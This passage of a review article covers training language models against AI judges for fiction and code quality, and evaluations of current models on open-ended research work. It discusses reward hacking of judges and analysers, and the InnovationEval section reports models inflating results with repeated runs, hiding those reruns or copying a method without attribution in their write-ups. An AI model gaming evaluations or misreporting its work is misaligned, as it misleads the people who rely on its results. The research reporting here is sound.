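For comparison, Motwani and colleagues trained the same model with absolute scores on a fixed rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues had done in medicine. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version levelled off at roughly 55% to 65% within a few hundred steps. With the new method, the win rate was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300, when training ended.

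These are the final win rates of the 4-billion-parameter model against its untrained self on two sets of writing prompts:

| Test | Judge | Fixed rubric | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FictionBench | GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing v3 | GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing v3 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% |
| Creative Writing v3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7% | 59.2% |

Claude's assessment of the trained model was the least favourable. When Claude scored each story alone against a rubric, the trained model averaged 40.0 out of 100, slightly below the original's 40.8.

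The new method also kept the writing more varied than the fixed rubric did. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. The model kept 93% of its original entropy under the new method and 73% under the fixed rubric. A score for repeated phrases fell from 11.5 to 7.5 under the new method and rose to 13.6 under the fixed rubric. These measures wouldn't show whether the model was telling much the same story every time in different words.

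Three professionals with experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained model and one by the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time overall, and less often on each specific quality, from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity. Longer stories had no significant advantage. All three readers agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55, while it was close to zero for the copy editors who labelled texts as slop. This fits the idea that comparing texts is easier than labelling them, though these pairs may also have differed more in quality.

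This is stronger human evidence than Meta's 38 judgements, which came from the researchers themselves. But the readers saw no stories from the fixed-rubric run, so the only evidence that the new method beats simpler ones comes from AI judges.

The published samples suggest what readers liked. In one, a reformed hacker on a first date can't resist criticising the other person's phone-unlock pattern. The original model repeats a passage about a card game word for word. The trained model doesn't repeat itself, and its dialogue has more tension. But its narrator ends by learning to "start seeing the beauty in the imperfections", and in another of its stories a politician tells a diplomat, "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror." Two of the 13 criteria ask for stories that don't spell out their emotions or themes, and the judge had applied both for at least 700 steps. The judge may have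 favoured such lines anyway, as did the model that preferred the AI version of Annie Ernaux's scene.

### Which part did the work?

Motwani and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two new ingredients. GPT-5.2 judged both tests:

| Rubric | Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Growing | Absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
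| Fixed | Wins | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Growing | Wins | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| Growing, first random order | Wins | 73.9% | 51.4% |
| Growing, second random order | Wins | 79.6% | 62.1% |
| Growing, third random order | Wins | 81.0% | 72.1% |

Most of the improvement in fiction came from rewarding wins. The growing rubric added 4.3 points on one test and 1.1 on the other. Both gains were smaller than the differences between runs that introduced the criteria in different orders. The planned order, from basic skills to originality, did no better than random orders on FictionBench.

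The growing rubric has a clearer advantage on other measures. On Creative Writing v3's Elo ratings, which also reflect the margin of victory, all four runs with a growing rubric and win-based rewards scored between 1,421 and 1,638, compared with 1,195 for the run with a fixed rubric. Without the growing rubric, entropy fell to 83% of its original level within 300 steps.

In medicine, the growing rubric mattered more. The researchers trained the same model on HealthBench conversations with 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and recognising an emergency, and added one every 50 steps:

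| Training | Gain on all of HealthBench | Gain on the consensus part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed general rubric, absolute scores | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Separate rubric for each question | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Growing rubric, wins | 14.6% | 25.4% |

The consensus part uses only criteria that several medical professionals approved. Wins add little here, probably because a judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without comparing it to another answer. A judge has more trouble deciding whether a story's plot is clear when it sees only that story.

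The 13 general criteria beat rubrics written for each question, which is surprising because Gunjal and colleagues found that generic criteria did worse. However, Motwani and colleagues based their criteria partly on HealthBench's own rubrics, which may have helped on this test. HealthBench could also have missed the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Training the judge as well

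A frozen judge can't adapt when the policy learns new ways to exploit it. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write answers and to compare them. It rewards answers for winning comparisons, and verdicts for agreeing with the overall ranking produced by all the model's verdicts. On story prompts, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had a 61.5% win rate against the original model, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. A version trained only to write had a 44.7% win rate against the full version. But the judging reward depends only on consistency, so a model could earn it by always preferring the more melodramatic story.

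The method also needed safeguards against two familiar biases, length and position. Without a rule that limited comparisons to texts of similar length and favoured the shorter winner, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few steps. When the researchers stopped swapping the order of the texts, the judge began to favour whichever came second.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a separate judge for Chinese writing. It writes criteria for each pair of texts, criticises both and then scores them. The judge depends on outside help, since it learned from about 10,000 human preferences and 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During policy training, it compares each answer with one chosen at random from the same group, because an older text would soon be too weak a comparison for an improving policy. A group of 16 then needs 15 comparisons,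 instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

On two sets of writing, the pairwise judge matched human preferences 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, while an ordinary reward model matched them 64.7% and 62.8% of the time. Training against the pairwise judge still worked better. A base model trained against the reward model ended up writing gibberish, which nonetheless scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55. In the run with the pairwise judge, the model's writing stayed readable. This is another case in which a judge's accuracy on fixed examples did not predict its effect in training well, although the two runs also used different training algorithms.

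The advantage was smaller when training began with a model that could already write. In 166 human comparisons, the version trained with the pairwise judge won 28, lost 18 and tied 120 against the version trained with the reward model, a difference that chance could easily produce. The pairwise-judge version won 47 comparisons and lost 13 against the starting model, which is much harder to explain by chance.

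### Turning writing into a game

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a question with a known answer. Its method, SpyRL, has five copies of a model write a story from the same prompt, but hides a fifth of the prompt from one of them, the "spy". All five then read the stories and vote on who the spy is. The game's software chose the spy, so it can check every vote and reward the correct ones.

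Writers earn more when fewer players suspect them. Let $m_s$ be the spy's votes, $m_i$ the votes for another writer $i$, and $\bar m$ the average for the four writers who saw the whole prompt. With both of the game's weighting constants set to 1, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -(m_s - \bar m), \qquad r_i = \tfrac14(m_s - \bar m) - (m_i - \bar m)$$

Suppose three players vote for the spy and two vote for a writer who saw everything but wrote a dull story. The spy gets −2.5, that writer gets −0.875 and the other three players get 1.125 each, so the scores add up to zero.

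Only the spy's identity can be checked, not the quality of the stories, so the writers' rewards still depend on opinion. The voting instructions amount to a short rubric, telling players to look for shallow stories, weak craft, clichés and departures from the prompt. They also tell players to treat a story that differs from the rest as suspicious, which could discourage originality. The game does make it possible to keep training the judge without human labels. In the mathematics version, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 68.2% before training to 79.5% when the judge kept learning, but only to 72.3% when the judge was frozen.

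SpyRL did well on fiction. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts. They placed SpyRL's stories above those of the original 4-billion-parameter model 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. Each student judged a different 40 prompts, so the study didn't measure how much readers agree. The largest gains were mostly in novelty and emotion, so the pressure to blend in doesn't seem to have made the stories duller.

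Wang and colleagues also trained a model using GPT-4o with a rubric as the judge, which cost about $900 in fees. SpyRL nearly tied with this model, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons, without paying for an outside judge. GPT-4o judged most of the automatic comparisons, and if it judged these, it may have favoured the model trained on its own verdicts. But SpyRL may have benefited from training for 100 rounds, while the rubric model trained for 50.

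Training with the game on one task still doesn't always improve performance on another. A model trained only on the mathematics version won 40.9% of story comparisons against the same model before training, while one trained on summaries won 59.1%.

### Does beating an earlier self show good writing?

A model that beats its earlier self may still write badly. Qwen3-4B sometimes repeats whole passages, and removing the repetition is enough to win many comparisons. Motwani and colleagues' training raised its win rate against the untrained 8-billion-parameter model from 12.1% to 40.0%, and against the 14-billion-parameter one from 1.8% to 27.9%. These are large gains for a model that learned only from its own judgement, but a developer who switched to an untrained model twice the size would still get stories that GPT-5.2 usually prefers. The human readers in these studies compared the trained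 models only with their starting points or with models trained in other ways, never with published fiction.

Win rates from AI judges can also overstate how well a model writes. In Ou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o preferred the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's stories to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81.3% of the time, and to its own 63.5% of the time. Training raised the win rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91.0%. Either a small open model already wrote much better stories than two leading commercial models of its day, or GPT-4o's preferences reflected something other than story quality.

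The judge's ability to recognize good writing probably limits how much this training can improve a model's stories. Even with Meta's rubrics, a 27-billion-parameter judge preferred machine-written stories to those of prize-winning novelists. A smaller judge without such rubrics is unlikely to do better. Once a policy's stories differ only in ways that its judge can't detect, the judge rates them equally and more training won't help.

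Larger models may be able to improve more. The win rate over the starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. It may not keep rising for frontier models, which seldom make mistakes as obvious as a repeated passage. Their remaining faults are more likely to be ones they miss when judging their own writing.

Motwani and colleagues also capped stories at 1,024 tokens during training, so their results may not extend to longer work. A novel or a research report can fail because of a decision made many pages earlier, and a judge comparing two finished works may not trace the problem back to that decision. The researchers suggest, but haven't yet tried, training on such work in stages, with a judge comparing first the sources a model has gathered, then its synthesis of them, and finally the report.

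## Code quality: tests check function, judges must check the rest

A program, like a long report, can suffer from an early decision that nobody notices until much later. Tests show whether the program gives the right results, but not whether other people can read the code, whether it repeats a function the project already has, or how hard it will be to change. They can also miss security holes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites an experiment in which attacks succeeded on about half of the server programs that worked correctly.

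Software maintainers consider code quality when they decide whether to accept, or "merge", a patch, which is a proposed set of changes to a program's code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real programming problems. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models can do.

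### Two patches that pass the same tests

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task from a C++ project that shows what tests miss. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning the program prints. Some warnings run over several lines, and there are two obvious ways to handle them. In simplified form:

```cpp
// Patch A
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes labels.\n"
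              << "Some links may stop working.\n";

// Patch B
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes labels.\n";
std::cerr     << "Some links may stop working.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the usual C++ channel for error messages, and `LOG_WARNING()` writes there too. Both patches print the same text, so a test that compares the output gives both the same result. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of patch B, which breaks one of the project's conditions for merging.

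Patch B causes trouble when somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()`, for instance to save warnings in a file. The file gets only the first line of the message, instead of the whole message as with patch A, and the developer has to search the code for every warning split this way.

A reward based only on tests gives both patches the same score, so training does not favour patch A and will keep reinforcing patch B if the policy usually writes code like it.

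### Measuring quality with a program

A program can count some faults. Static analysers inspect code without running it and report problems such as an unused variable or a password written into a file. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several of them into a reward. Every finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to $W$, the quality score is $1/(1+W)$, and the full reward is

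$$R = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of tests passed. No judge takes part, and the analysis takes less than a second per answer.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality term. These are the results on held-out problems:

| Model | Quality without the term | Quality with it | Correctness without the term | Correctness with it |
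|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The models could have learned to raise the analysers' quality score without writing better code. To check, human experts compared 159 pairs of Qwen solutions without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the quality-trained model's solution 78.6% of the time. This is good evidence of a real improvement, but the quality-trained model also passed more tests, so in some pairs the experts may have been choosing working code over broken code. The problems were also synthetic, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would follow the conventions of a large existing project.

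The weights in this reward look risky. A program with no quality faults earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7 even if it fails every test, while a program that passes every test but has one medium-severity fault, with a weight of 2.5, earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5, or about 0.64. The weakest model, OLMo, did start writing tidier code that was correct less often. Kadam reports that policies trained on a single automatic quality signal can end up writing trivial code, which makes sense, since an empty function gives an analyser very little to flag.

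*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces REAL, a method that also combines program analysers with unit tests. The analysers look for security defects, such as vulnerability to SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into an input field. They also look for maintainability defects, such as missing type annotations (labels that state what kind of data a function expects). REAL needs no reference solutions, and Yao and colleagues report that it beats earlier methods on functionality and quality combined. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a weaker safeguard. It awards a score from the analyser Pylint only if the code has valid syntax, but a function that does nothing would also meet that condition.

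Kadam's own experiments give a reason to be wary of these scores. They compare quality techniques with "best-of-n", which means generating several programs and keeping the one that a ranking program ranks highest. With the same amount of computing, fine-tuning and repeated feedback from an analyser beat best-of-n only on the faults that the analysers count. AI judges rated the feedback method's code lower than best-of-n's on every model. In a wider comparison of 66 techniques on one model, only one clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, which is about what chance would produce. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so Robeyns and Aitchison's blind comparison is more valuable than its size suggests.

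A standard analyser would also miss the fault in patch B, unless someone wrote a rule about `LOG_WARNING()`. Most such conventions are specific to one project, and a judge has to infer them from the surrounding code.

### Letting a judge rank the patches that work

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses tests to identify working patches and a judge to rank them. The policy makes 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers keep only the tasks with both passing and failing attempts. The judge examines all the attempts at a task side by side, and it can open files and run its own checks. It ranks the passing patches by five standards: a suitable approach, precision, no unnecessary changes, no unwanted side effects, and consistency with the rest of the code. It must cite evidence for any criticism and may declare a tie.

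The ranking gives each passing patch a factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1. Its advantage is then

$$A_i^{\star} = (1-\bar R)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

where $\bar R$ is the share of attempts that passed and $\bar f$ is the average factor among them. Failed attempts keep their usual advantage of $-\bar R$. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, and the judge's ranking gives them factors of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. With tests alone, each would have an advantage of 0.5. Now the two best get 0.67 each and the others get 0.40 and 0.27. The total is still 2, which turns out to matter. When Dong and colleagues lowered the weaker patches' advantages without raising the others, the penalties for failure outweighed the rewards for success, the agents' runs grew rapidly longer, and results became unstable.

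This seems better than adding the two signals together. A broken patch gains nothing by looking tidy, and a mistaken judge can only move credit from one working patch to another. Policies in the medical experiments learned to exploit their judges' errors. A coding policy could still do that here, but it would also have to pass the tests.

Under this scheme, even the clumsiest working patch has a positive advantage, so training still makes it more likely. The method also discards every task the policy always solves, although quality is the only thing left to learn from those tasks. And a judge that rewards small changes may end up rewarding patches that fix too little.

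Dong and colleagues tested the method on a 310-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. Compared with training on tests alone, it gave higher pass rates in the later stages of training on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and the agent needed fewer steps and tokens. Rewarding quality therefore didn't reduce correctness, and may have improved it. The researchers measured quality through a blinded comparison of working solutions against a rubric, which doesn't show what maintainers would merge. The judging is also slow, taking about 2,000 seconds per group with Claude Opus 5 and about 600 with a judge the team trained for the purpose.

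*Training Against Slop* (2026), from the coding-agent company Cosine, describes a commercial version of the idea. In training, Cosine penalises working code for needless complexity, duplicated functions, dead code and departures from a project's habits. It checks for these inside a reconstruction of the surrounding codebase, because a function can look perfect on its own and still duplicate one in another file. Training raised Kimi K2.6's score on Slop-Bench by 5.6 points, a relative gain of about 28%, but only to about 26. Cosine reports no human comparison, and if Slop-Bench counts the same faults that the reward penalised, some gain would be expected.

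Several other projects train coding agents with judges that mainly grade how the agent works. In *Orchard* (2026), the quality of the patch carries 15% of the rubric's weight. The other 85% depends on how well the agent tested its own work, for instance whether a wrong patch would fail the agent's tests. The scores rose during training, but the same judge supplied both the scores and the reward. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues use a judge that can see the correct patch to choose among possible next steps while an agent works. They then fine-tune the model on the runs that end in passing tests. The judge's four criteria cover habits such as following a sensible workflow and avoiding unproductive loops. They report higher test accuracy than selecting runs by tests alone. Careful work probably leads to better code, but an agent could follow the whole workflow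 and still submit patch B.

### Where a judge makes a poor substitute for tests

Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch* includes an experiment in which a judge takes over work that tests could do. The researchers built AutoInteract, a system that turns coding tasks into conversations with a simulated user, who might clarify or change a request halfway through. A task is useful for training only if it is neither too easy nor impossible, so a weak model and a strong model each tried every candidate task three times. The system kept a task only if the weak model scored at most 40% and the strong model at least 70%.

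In the full version, the system ran the models' answers against tests to get those scores. In the variant, a judge compared the answers with the correct solution without running anything. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each set of tasks:

| Training data | Competition problems | The same problems as conversations | Work on real projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
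| None (starting model) | 36.8 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 21.0 |
| Tasks selected with executed tests | 42.8 | 43.2 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Tasks selected with a judge | 28.0 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

Using the judge to choose training tasks cut the gain from training from 13 points to 4, and on ordinary competition problems it left the model worse than before training. The judge saw the correct answers and only chose the tasks, while the reward came from tests in both cases. The researchers think the judge let through faulty problems that running the code would have exposed.

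The experiment concerns only correctness, so it doesn't show that a judge would be bad at deciding which of two working patches is easier to read. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports a similar result for correctness. Models trained with rewards from two existing reward models, one general and one made for code, scored on average 7.68 and 3.82 points lower than models trained with rewards from tests.

Tests need checking too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests as one reason for dropping that benchmark. Lu and colleagues explain that tests accept wrong solutions when they cover too little and reject correct ones when they require an exact function name or error message. A judge that reads the request can sometimes catch either mistake, which is a reason to use both tests and judges even when only correctness matters.

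### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, the benchmark from which the `LOG_WARNING()` task comes, tries to grade a patch as a maintainer would. Its makers at the AI company Cognition had more than 20 experienced open-source developers write tasks and criteria for projects they maintain. The grading mixes programs and judges:

| Question | Method | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Tests, which a model may first adapt to the patch's own function names | A program |
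| Does it break anything or violate formatting rules? | The project's own commands | A program |
| Do the agent's tests detect the original problem? | Running them on the old code, where they must fail | A program |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, and sometimes a reading of the change | A program, sometimes with a judge |
| Is it readable, well designed and in keeping with the project? | A review against written instructions | A judge |

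Maintainers mark a criterion as a "blocker" if they would refuse a patch that failed it. A patch that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Patch B fails a blocker, so it scores 0 even though the program behaves perfectly.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers what a good developer would do without being told. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. A judge that favors small patches might mark down the extra fix.

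The best model at the release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is an average score, so it doesn't mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of the patches. A patch that clears every blocker can score at most 1, so at least 49.1% of attempts cleared them all. If those patches met 90% of the criteria by weight on average, the share that cleared every blocker would be about 55%.

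FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply in everyday work, so they might have merged some of the patches it fails. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because a closer audit found problems in the original.

The same grading could technically serve as a reward, since it returns a number between 0 and 1 and much of it runs without a judge. The criteria have also had more scrutiny than most training rubrics. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, wrote an unusual but valid one to see whether the criteria wrongly failed it, and then wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out.

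The time required is a serious obstacle, since each task took its author more than 40 hours. Meta's researchers drew on a pool of 19,000 tasks from real projects for AutoInteract. At 40 hours each, that many tasks would take 760,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work. Developers could save much of this time by writing criteria once for a whole project, but those criteria would miss violations like patch B's, which broke a rule specific to one task.

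Blockers can also leave GRPO without a training signal, because every attempt at a hard task may fail one and score 0. Dong and colleagues' arrangement would help only if some attempts pass every blocker.

A policy in training would also search for loopholes far more persistently than a task's author can. For example, a rule that an agent's tests must fail on the old code catches empty tests, and a developer would also require the tests to pass on the new code. But a test that only checks whether a function called `LOG_WARNING` exists meets both conditions, and it would still pass if the function printed nonsense. The judge might notice this, or a maintainer could write another rule, but in either case somebody has to keep reading what the policy produces.

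### Costs that come later

The main harm of bad code is the work it causes in the months after the merge, which neither tests nor a judge can observe. Tests check what the program does today, and a judge can only predict how the design will hold up. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that the usual coding benchmarks don't measure this later work either, because they score controlled runs and don't follow the accepted code in ongoing projects.

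Studies that follow code over time, several of which Kadam summarises, provide evidence of these problems. In SlopCodeBench, agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and in most runs the code became more bloated and its structure got worse. Agents told to care about quality started with cleaner code, but it deteriorated just as fast. A study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, found a large increase in development speed that soon faded, while the increase in complexity and analyser warnings lasted.

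The SlopCodeBench result is a particular problem for judge-based training. A judge that grades one patch at a time rewards something like the cleaner start. If code quality declines because of how an agent builds on existing code, a policy could score well on every patch and still leave messy code after twenty of them.

During training, developers could test how easy the patched code is to change. After the policy writes a patch, another agent would try to make a change that the policy hadn't known about, and the reward would depend on whether that change passed its tests and how much code it had to touch. For patches A and B, the change might be to save warnings in a file, and patch A would win without anyone judging its style. With 16 attempts per task and three later changes for each, this would require 48 extra agent runs per task, on top of the 16 that training already needs. The reward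 would also measure how easily an agent, rather than a human, can change the code. An agent that can search a whole project in seconds may hardly be slowed down by duplication that would take a human developer an afternoon to handle.

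## How current models do on work that resists checking

The leading AI companies don't publish their full training methods, so nobody outside them knows how much they train their models against judges. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, describes reinforcement learning as moving from mathematics and coding competitions into messier real-world work. That could mean more judges, more checkers or both. Outsiders can only test the finished models and try to infer how they were trained.

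### What a finished model can reveal

A single test score doesn't show why a commercial model is good or bad at writing research plans. Its skill comes from several stages of training, so it may have learned to write good plans from a judge, from experts' examples or from practice at mathematics. If its plans are bad, the developer may have trained it against a judge without success, or may never have tried.

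Low scores on open-ended work count against the boldest claims for AI judges. The leading companies have strong judges, plenty of computing power and customers who would pay for help with such work. If their models still do it badly, the companies either haven't applied judge-based training to it on a large scale or haven't yet made that training work well enough.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on work its own staff do. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

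In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's own tasks. They scored the work by the share of criteria it met on the rubric Epoch would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

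A second report in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The benchmarks therefore did not reflect a large difference in how well the models do this work. Better judges in training could explain the difference, but so could better examples or many other choices that Anthropic and OpenAI keep private.

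The two companies rank in a different order on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. The research firm SemiAnalysis made it with specialist partners. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. The 17-point gap may partly reflect the kind of work Epoch does.

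The finding that no model passed a single task also makes models look less capable than they are, because the test drops tasks once models can do them. In October, for example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

The pass mark also hides progress, because a task counts as passed only when the work meets every criterion. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

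| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real criteria aren't independent, but the pattern should be similar. A model can improve a lot while passing almost no tasks, then start passing many within a short time. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the best average rose from 65% to 82% between reports published less than a month apart. Hong also found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not of an employee.

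In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who used such a model as a judge might wrongly conclude that the policy had overtaken people.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate, as a website, a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it, but noticed none of them itself, even though it had other agents criticise every word of the site. The optimists' case depends on models recognising good work more easily than they produce it, but here the model could produce the better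 version and didn't see that the first one was dull.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch's InnovationEval tests whether a model can discover a new machine learning technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first target, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Epoch gave each of them 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

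By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have got even that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left them out. A judge that read only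 Sol's write-up would not have known about the reruns and might have rewarded the false gain. A judge would need the full record of the experiments to grade research reliably.

A program can measure how well a training method works, so a missing checker doesn't explain this failure. But each trial takes a lot of computing, which means a model can't practise inventing methods as often as it practises competition problems.

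Knowing the answer didn't solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partially copying SDPO, without mentioning its source, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it failed to match the published result. These models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. However, InnovationEval has had only one target so far, and SDPO worked well enough to publish, so many human researchers with the same problem and budget might not have matched it.

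Models did much better in Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), which isolates one part of research. The model designs experiments on a given problem and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same for every model, writes the code. *TasteVal* measures how much computing the model needs to match an expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. There were only eight tasks, and the models did not have to choose the problem or a way to score the result.

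When nobody has done that for the model, results are worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses a study in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled all the engineering without help but performed poorly on the research. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour answers that resemble their own.

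### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports figures from everyday use instead of a test. Working without help, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI measured success by having an AI agent classify each task by its outcome, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, they probably omit much of the open-ended work. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The rise understates progress if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they only learned which tasks suit an agent.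 Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report needed at least one human intervention.

Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Ease of checking can't fully explain this gap, because a program can test serving code for correct output and speed, while monitoring a run requires judging whether an odd reading matters. Other differences may have contributed. Serving code has to fit into a large private system and may have to meet stricter standards, and the two kinds of task may differ in length.

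Models perform unevenly even across fields with many checkable tasks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Does open-ended skill follow a lower curve?

Toby Ord expects performance on unverifiable tasks to level off below performance on verifiable ones. OpenAI's two figures can't test this, because S-curves with very different ceilings pass through both. The table extends one curve with a ceiling of 100% and another with a ceiling of 60%:

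| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 23% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 46% |
| May 2027 | 71% | 57% |
| December 2027 | 87% | 59% |

A third measurement next spring would help separate these two curves if the mix of tasks stayed the same. It would still mostly test well-defined work, not the kind Ord has in mind.

Epoch's office tasks are closer to what Ord means, and scores on them show no sign of a plateau yet. The trend in Sherburn's results, however, depends on the measure. Measured by efficiency, the best models' performance has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final score, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

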